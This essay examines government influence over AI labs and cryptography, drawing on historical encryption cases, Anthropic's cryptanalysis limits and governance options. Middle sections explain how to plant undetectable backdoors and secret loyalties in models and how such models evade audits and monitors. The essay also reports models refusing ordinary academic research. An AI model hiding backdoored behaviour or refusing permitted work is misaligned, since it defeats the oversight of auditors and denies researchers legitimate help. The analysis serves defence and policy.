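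Restrictions could also hurt defenders. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws could leave businesses and the government more exposed. His example is Clipper, whose weakness came to light because Matt Blaze was free to look for it. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, adds that engineers need AI models to understand a new attack, find the systems it affects and design replacements. Post-quantum methods particularly need scrutiny for flaws, as the sudden failure of SIKE showed.

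Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad limits would be a catastrophe for public research. He expects large companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers can't get. In his view, students would go to other countries, and some professors would join AI labs and do work that is effectively secret. The NSA could then gain, through AI safety, the control over academic cryptography that it has sought for half a century. These are predictions from someone whose own work is at stake, and the effects would depend heavily on how broad the rules are.

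Both sides sometimes confuse keeping a known attack secret with stopping the search for new ones. The case for temporary secrecy is strong, since a delay helps people who are changing their encryption, and software researchers also commonly wait for a repair before they publish. Goldwasser's point doesn't defeat this case, because an adversary who would eventually find the attack may still find it later than if it were in a journal. The case for stopping the search is weaker, because if the labs don't know how far an attack can go, they can't tell a bank whether it has one year or ten to change its encryption.

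### Anthropic's limits on Claude

On 8 December Anthropic also changed the rules for its customers. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* bans using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that its security depends on. New safeguards in three of its models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, block such requests. The safeguards cover attacks on today's standard algorithms, on their post-quantum replacements and on the design of secure communication protocols.

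Customers can still add encryption to an app, replace outdated ciphers and look for bugs in encryption code, so Claude should help a programmer find a mistake like the browser bug behind FREAK. Claude would probably refuse to help an outside researcher repeat Anthropic's July work on AES.

The company makes no exception for customers in its Cyber Verification Program, which checks the identity and purpose of security professionals. It admits that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity (the study of how difficult problems are to solve).

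Anthropic expects the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, or fewer than one in 16,000. Very few of Claude's users are cryptographers, so the figure would be just as small if the safeguards blocked most of what a cryptographer wanted to do. It is therefore a poor measure of the effect on the field.

Grubbs had already heard from colleagues that leading models had refused to help with ordinary academic research, in some cases only weeks after helping with the same kind of work. He gives no numbers, and he was writing on the day Anthropic announced its policy, so he could not yet know how strictly it would apply. A researcher can still work by hand or use another company's model. But AI models have become so useful in mathematics that researchers without them may fall behind colleagues inside the labs.

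### How the two episodes differ

The NSA had a better public reason for caution in 2026 than in 1977. Hellman and his colleagues had invented ways to protect messages, and publication mainly hurt the NSA, which wanted to read them. The 2026 research involved an attack on working encryption, which threatens everyone who uses it.

The agency did not rely mainly on law in either period. The secrecy orders of 1978 had legal force, but they covered two inventions and lasted only months. Researchers could ignore the later voluntary review without risk, and those who feared prosecution could rely on the Constitution and perhaps on a university's lawyers. The reported request of 2026 apparently has no legal force either, but the labs must also consider their government contracts and export licences. Their customers have even less protection than Hellman did. The right to free speech limits what the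 government can forbid, but it doesn't oblige a company to sell a model that answers questions about elliptic curves. A customer who suspected that officials had forced the company to restrict its model would need evidence from private conversations.

The NSA also had far fewer people to persuade in 2026. The voluntary review of 1981 worked only if each author chose to send in a paper, and any of them could publish anyway. In 2026 the agency could reach most of the leading American research through three companies, and its talks with them stayed secret for months. The companies could also apply the limits to everyone who used their models.

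This advantage may not last, because independent discovery is likely in mathematics. GCHQ and the American academics discovered public-key cryptography separately, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses within months of each other. The joint statement does not make clear whether they found the same weaknesses, but it shows that more than one company had models capable of such work.

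One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese labs kept working at full speed, the pause would already have used up about two-thirds of that lead. The comparison is rough, since a lab with an equally good model might not try the same problem or have the computing power to solve it. But even the full 90 days would cover only a small part of the time needed to change encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish changing their own until the first half of 2027, and federal agencies have until 2030.

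## How far the record applies to AI labs

The main cases of agency involvement in encryption differ in the means used, the security gained and who bore the cost.

| Case | Means | Open or secret | Security gained | Who bore the cost | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES, 1970s | Advice on the design | Open cipher, secret reasons | Strong tables for banks | Users left with 56-bit keys | Academics rediscovered the attack; NSA's own history |
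| Export controls, until 2000 | Licences | Open rules, some secret refusals | Slower spread of encryption abroad | Americans with weak versions; websites in 2015–16 | Public from the start; researchers found the leftover flaws |
| Clipper, 1993–96 | Purchases and a voluntary standard | Open plan, secret cipher | Little, as few people bought it | AT&T and its customers | Government announcement; Blaze's test |
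| Dual EC, 2004–14 | A standard and a reported payment | Suspected secret backdoor | None shown for users | RSA's and Juniper's customers | Researchers' warning in 2007; leak in 2013 |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Ownership | Secret | Intelligence for the owners | Customers and staff | Journalists with internal histories, 2020 |
| Windows flaws, to 2020 | Keeping or reporting flaws | Secret until a theft or announcement | One serious flaw repaired | WannaCry's victims | Stolen tools; NSA announcement |
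| Research limits, 1977–81 | Secrecy orders, voluntary review | Mostly open | Little | Inventors and academics | Newspapers and universities |
| Apple, from 2025 | Legal order | Secret | Not published | British customers | Press reports; tribunal ruling |
| Research pause, 2026 | Reported private request | Secret | Perhaps time to change encryption | Labs and outside cryptographers | Unnamed sources in the press |

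Users gained most where outsiders could inspect the result, as with the DES tables and the repaired Windows flaw. But the table can include only cases that became public. It may leave out cases where an agency quietly helped a company stop a break-in, and it would leave out any backdoor that nobody has found.

### Looking for a backdoor in a model

Most customers of a closed AI model see only its answers. Someone who has the weights can inspect them, but they are billions of numbers, not instructions. Banerjee and Aarne point out in *AI Integrity* (2026) that programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, while a model learns its behaviour from data. Tampering with that data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

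Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's accuracy tests, but the company can get any application approved by changing a few minor digits in it.

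One of their methods uses digital signatures:

1. The company makes a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures, and builds the checking process into the model.
2. For each application, the model checks whether certain minor digits form a valid signature on the rest.
3. If they don't, the model decides normally. If they do, it gives the answer the company wants.

An auditor without the private key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. That takes about 2^128 attempts with a typical modern scheme, whereas Blaze needed about 65,000 to get past Clipper's 16-bit checksum. Having many doctored applications would not help the auditor make a new one. The proof assumes only that nobody can forge the signatures, and the method works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that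 an auditor who can read the weights may find the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed data and training program, and cheats only in choosing the random numbers that the program starts from. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly chosen ones would mean solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. For one type of model, that problem is related to the lattice problems behind the new post-quantum cryptography standards.

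This stronger proof covers only simple networks with a single hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that nobody had tested the construction on a real architecture. In one version, the backdoor was useless because an attacker without the key could fool the model more effectively than the person who planted it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed some of these limits. Their networks have many layers, and the first multiplies the input *x* by a fixed table of random numbers, *A*. A dishonest trainer picks a secret change *z* first, then generates a table for which *Az* is almost zero. For any input:

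*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*

The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for *x* and *x* + *z*, so the network treats two quite different inputs as almost identical. An attacker could use this to slip a forbidden image past a filter. Honestly generated tables also have such a *z*, so its existence doesn't prove tampering, but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. The same is true of the secret number *d* in Dual EC.

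Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on small pictures of clothes, and their proof requires a random first layer that training never changes, which large language models don't have. Other researchers have shown how to hide backdoors in language models in theory, but with cryptographic tools that are far too slow to use. These proofs show that passing every test cannot, in general, prove that a model has no backdoor, but they don't show that anyone could plant a perfectly hidden one in Claude or GPT.

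### What an outsider can plant, and what an insider can

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, describes a limit on attackers who can influence a model only by labelling some of its training examples to mark which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour. If training on those examples teaches the model the secret rule for which inputs trigger it, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the backdoor never works.

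Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and neither did better than chance when it was a hard cryptographic key. But the defender needs the weights and real examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker would make those examples scarce.

Kaneko's result is more reassuring about foreign spies who post poisoned text online than about a lab's own government. Outsiders can still do damage with such text. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. But an agency with a lab's cooperation would not need to use training examples, because it could influence the random numbers or edit the weights directly. Kaneko's proof does not cover either method.

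A remedy for rigged random numbers is for the customer to supply the numbers, or for several independent parties to generate them together. This works if the lab only rents out computers to run an agreed program. It is much harder to apply when the lab also designs the training, as every frontier AI lab does.

### Models with a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a state, a company or one of the lab's own executives. Unlike a backdoor, which needs a signal to trigger it, such a model could use its own judgement about when to help that actor.

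In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted a different politician.

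They then tried to detect the loyalty from the outside, using methods that included questioning the models directly, writing part of the models' replies for them, and having the models write both sides of a conversation. None of these methods worked when the auditors knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or even when they knew which kind of user triggered it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, they succeeded between 0 and 17% of the time, depending on the model and the method. An automated auditing program did little better.

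Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples of it and picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though it raised more false alarms as the poisoned share fell. The researchers used modest numbers of test questions and fairly small models. They did not disguise the poisoned data, though a skilled agency might. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that harmless-looking data can also pass on hidden traits.

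No public evidence shows that an intelligence agency has asked an AI lab to build a backdoor or a secret loyalty into a model. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and independence needed for the most sophisticated kind of secret loyalty, in which a model would scheme on someone's behalf without any trigger. Agencies also use these models, so they have a strong reason to keep them free of backdoors and secret loyalties.

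A warning might come from inside the company, as at Crypto AG, where engineers kept finding the weaknesses. The people who prepare training data at an AI lab are in a similar position, and they would need a safe way to report what they found to someone outside the company.

### Whether customers can leave

In the 1990s, a customer who distrusted American encryption could use a program like PGP, buy a foreign product or hire a programmer to implement a published cipher. Almost no customer today could afford to train a replacement for a frontier AI model.

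Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent to the foreign encryption products. The best are Chinese and trail the best American models by some months, which matters little for most office work. A customer who downloads one can run it without a company monitoring requests, closing accounts or quietly changing the model. If the US government were known to be influencing how American models answer foreign customers, many of those customers could switch to open-weight models.

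But switching would not solve the problem of hidden behaviour. Having the weights helps researchers look for a backdoor, but they may still miss it, and a customer worried about American influence may only exchange it for Chinese influence. Someone who left Crypto AG for the Swiss firm Omnisec could also have ended up with an insecure machine. The few months' difference matters most in cybersecurity, where a slightly better model may find flaws that an older one misses.

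Customers are also unlikely to leave over influence they don't know about. Crypto AG kept selling for decades while its ownership was secret. Buying from several labs offers some protection because customers can compare their answers, but it offers much less if the same agency influences all of them.

### Whether the state has a better reason this time

The NSA sought weaker encryption mostly to keep reading other people's messages. Governments have stronger reasons to be involved in AI, because foreign spies want to steal the models and criminals could use a capable one to break into hospitals or banks that aren't the lab's customers.

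The labs and the government also need each other's knowledge. The think tank CNAS (2025) observed that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, which lack expertise in national security. According to Defense One (2026), Representative Jim Himes argued in May 2026 that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools.

These reasons support protecting the labs and testing their models, but they don't by themselves support secret control over what a lab publishes or how its models treat customers. Testing also doesn't require control by an intelligence agency. NIST (2026) says that developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do.

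Some critics reject how officials and labs describe the danger. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of an arms race with China has lowered safety standards for military AI. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that experts should measure a danger and elected institutions should decide how much of it to accept. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption met neither condition, because the National Research Council could find no analysis behind it and Congress had not set it.

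Starr's division of labour is harder to apply when measurements are secret and models change every few months. But a legislature can decide in advance which abilities justify holding a model back, and leave specialists to test each model.

### A state project, a partnership or an arm's-length regulator

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state leadership in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a start-up could not protect superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, from a determined Chinese effort to steal it. He also thought a chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as one should not command nuclear weapons. He added that private labs in a race might skip safety work, while a single project could use some of its lead to do it.

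Aschenbrenner compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not necessarily mean nationalisation. Congress would provide the money and some oversight, and a few hundred researchers would work at a secure site. He expected this to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. He said he was mainly predicting it, although he also thought the alternatives were worse.

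His argument about theft agrees with RAND's finding that labs alone probably can't stop the most capable states from stealing from them. His argument about the chain of command is weaker. Crypto AG belonged to two democratic governments, and Swiss intelligence knew its secret, yet no Swiss defence minister was told until 2019. A government can own a project without its elected leaders knowing what the project does. A single project would also remove the rival labs whose researchers might notice something wrong.

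*Soft Nationalization* considers a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It expects the government to gain control gradually, through many separate measures. So far, events in 2026 fit gradual control better than a new Manhattan Project. The labs remained separate companies, while officials used a supply-chain label, an export order, a voluntary review and private requests.

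In a partnership, the labs would stay in charge of their models and get help from the government. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to improve the labs' security, drawing on interviews and on seven sets of American security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care.

| Option | Who leads | Security | Compliance | Burden on labs |
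|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | New institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the government | Federal purchasing officials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A group of companies and experts | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Each lab, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements. No column covers the danger that Dual EC and Crypto AG illustrate, which is that an agency could use its position for its own purposes. Compulsory standards run by a civilian department might still score well on that, because the rules would be public. Voluntary cooperation puts the least burden on labs, but it could involve a lot of private contact with the NSA.

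Some of RAND's suggestions would limit that contact. Labs would first say what information they needed, and one agency would handle communication with them. Officials could share short declassified summaries that describe a threat without revealing its source, so that fewer lab employees would need security clearances. One industry expert told RAND that the government sent too many technical details that companies could get themselves and too few assessments of which states were targeting them.

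The third possibility is for a civilian regulator to test models while staying independent of both the labs and the intelligence agencies. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it is weak. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the government blocked them in June 2026, and its results had little influence on the decision. Presidential advisers and business leaders apparently had more influence.

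Making CAISI's tests compulsory might not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were late. If CAISI were too understaffed to test on time, it would hardly constrain anyone. The institute notes that with only about five frontier labs to cover, government testers could be faster than a new industry of private ones.

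### Safeguards tested against the cases

A civilian agency was already in charge when Dual EC became a standard, but it had too few experts to judge the NSA's advice. CAISI would need its own experts, steady funding and a director officials could not easily overrule. The other main civilian agency, CISA, has lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center.

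Publishing the reasons would have settled the argument over the elliptic curves and shown that the 56-bit key was a compromise. But publishing the reasons for the DES tables would have revealed a method of attack. An agency with a similar problem today could write down its reasons, keep the document secret and publish a hash of it. When the agency later released the document, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that it hadn't been changed. This would stop officials from inventing better reasons afterwards, though it wouldn't prove that the original ones were honest.

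A legal basis helps most when someone can challenge the decision. Apple and Anthropic could put their cases to judges, unlike firms that the State Department refused an export licence. A lab that receives a private request has no decision to challenge. When officials ask a lab to delay research or a model, Congress could require them to put the request in writing, name the law they rely on and send a copy to its intelligence committees. Officials could still give urgent warnings about spies informally, since they wouldn't be asking the lab to give anything up.

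Outside reviewers with security clearances can examine what the public can't see, but their remit has often been too narrow. The panel on the Clipper chip examined its cipher, but the flaw was in another part of the chip, and the reviewers of Dual EC could not investigate the NSA. The Senate committee that looked into DES had wider access, but its public summary left out the push for a 48-bit key. Reviewers of an AI lab should therefore be able to see both the agency's requests and the lab's response, and to publish a dissent with the secrets removed. Some of the reviewers should not depend on the agency for contracts or further access.

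Secrecy also needs an end date. The bargaining over the DES key and the ownership of Crypto AG stayed secret for decades, far longer than customers needed to replace a product. A new attack on encryption might reasonably stay secret until important users have changed their encryption. A request to hold back an AI model should expire much sooner, perhaps after 90 days, because competitors may have a similar model within months. Officials could ask a judge to renew it. They could also keep informants' names secret for decades without hiding that the request was made.

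The hardest safeguard to arrange is separating the people who protect labs from those who exploit flaws. Separate departments under one director may not reassure a lab, because Extended Random, which would have helped anyone attacking Dual EC, came mainly from the NSA's defensive side. Ian Levy's argument for keeping both groups in one agency still has some merit.

Security testing could be divided according to the access each task needs. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that intelligence agencies test the security of a lab's networks while private specialists try to poison its models. NSA testers would then not need access to training data, random numbers or weights. The contract could also require them to tell software makers about every flaw they used, although the agency would then probably hold back its best methods.

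The tools for checking models need to be independent too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to get these tools from someone other than the developer of the model being tested, and to buy AI from several companies. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. An agency or employee able to corrupt a model might also corrupt the lab's own monitor, so a second monitor built elsewhere would give outsiders a better chance of noticing the tampering.
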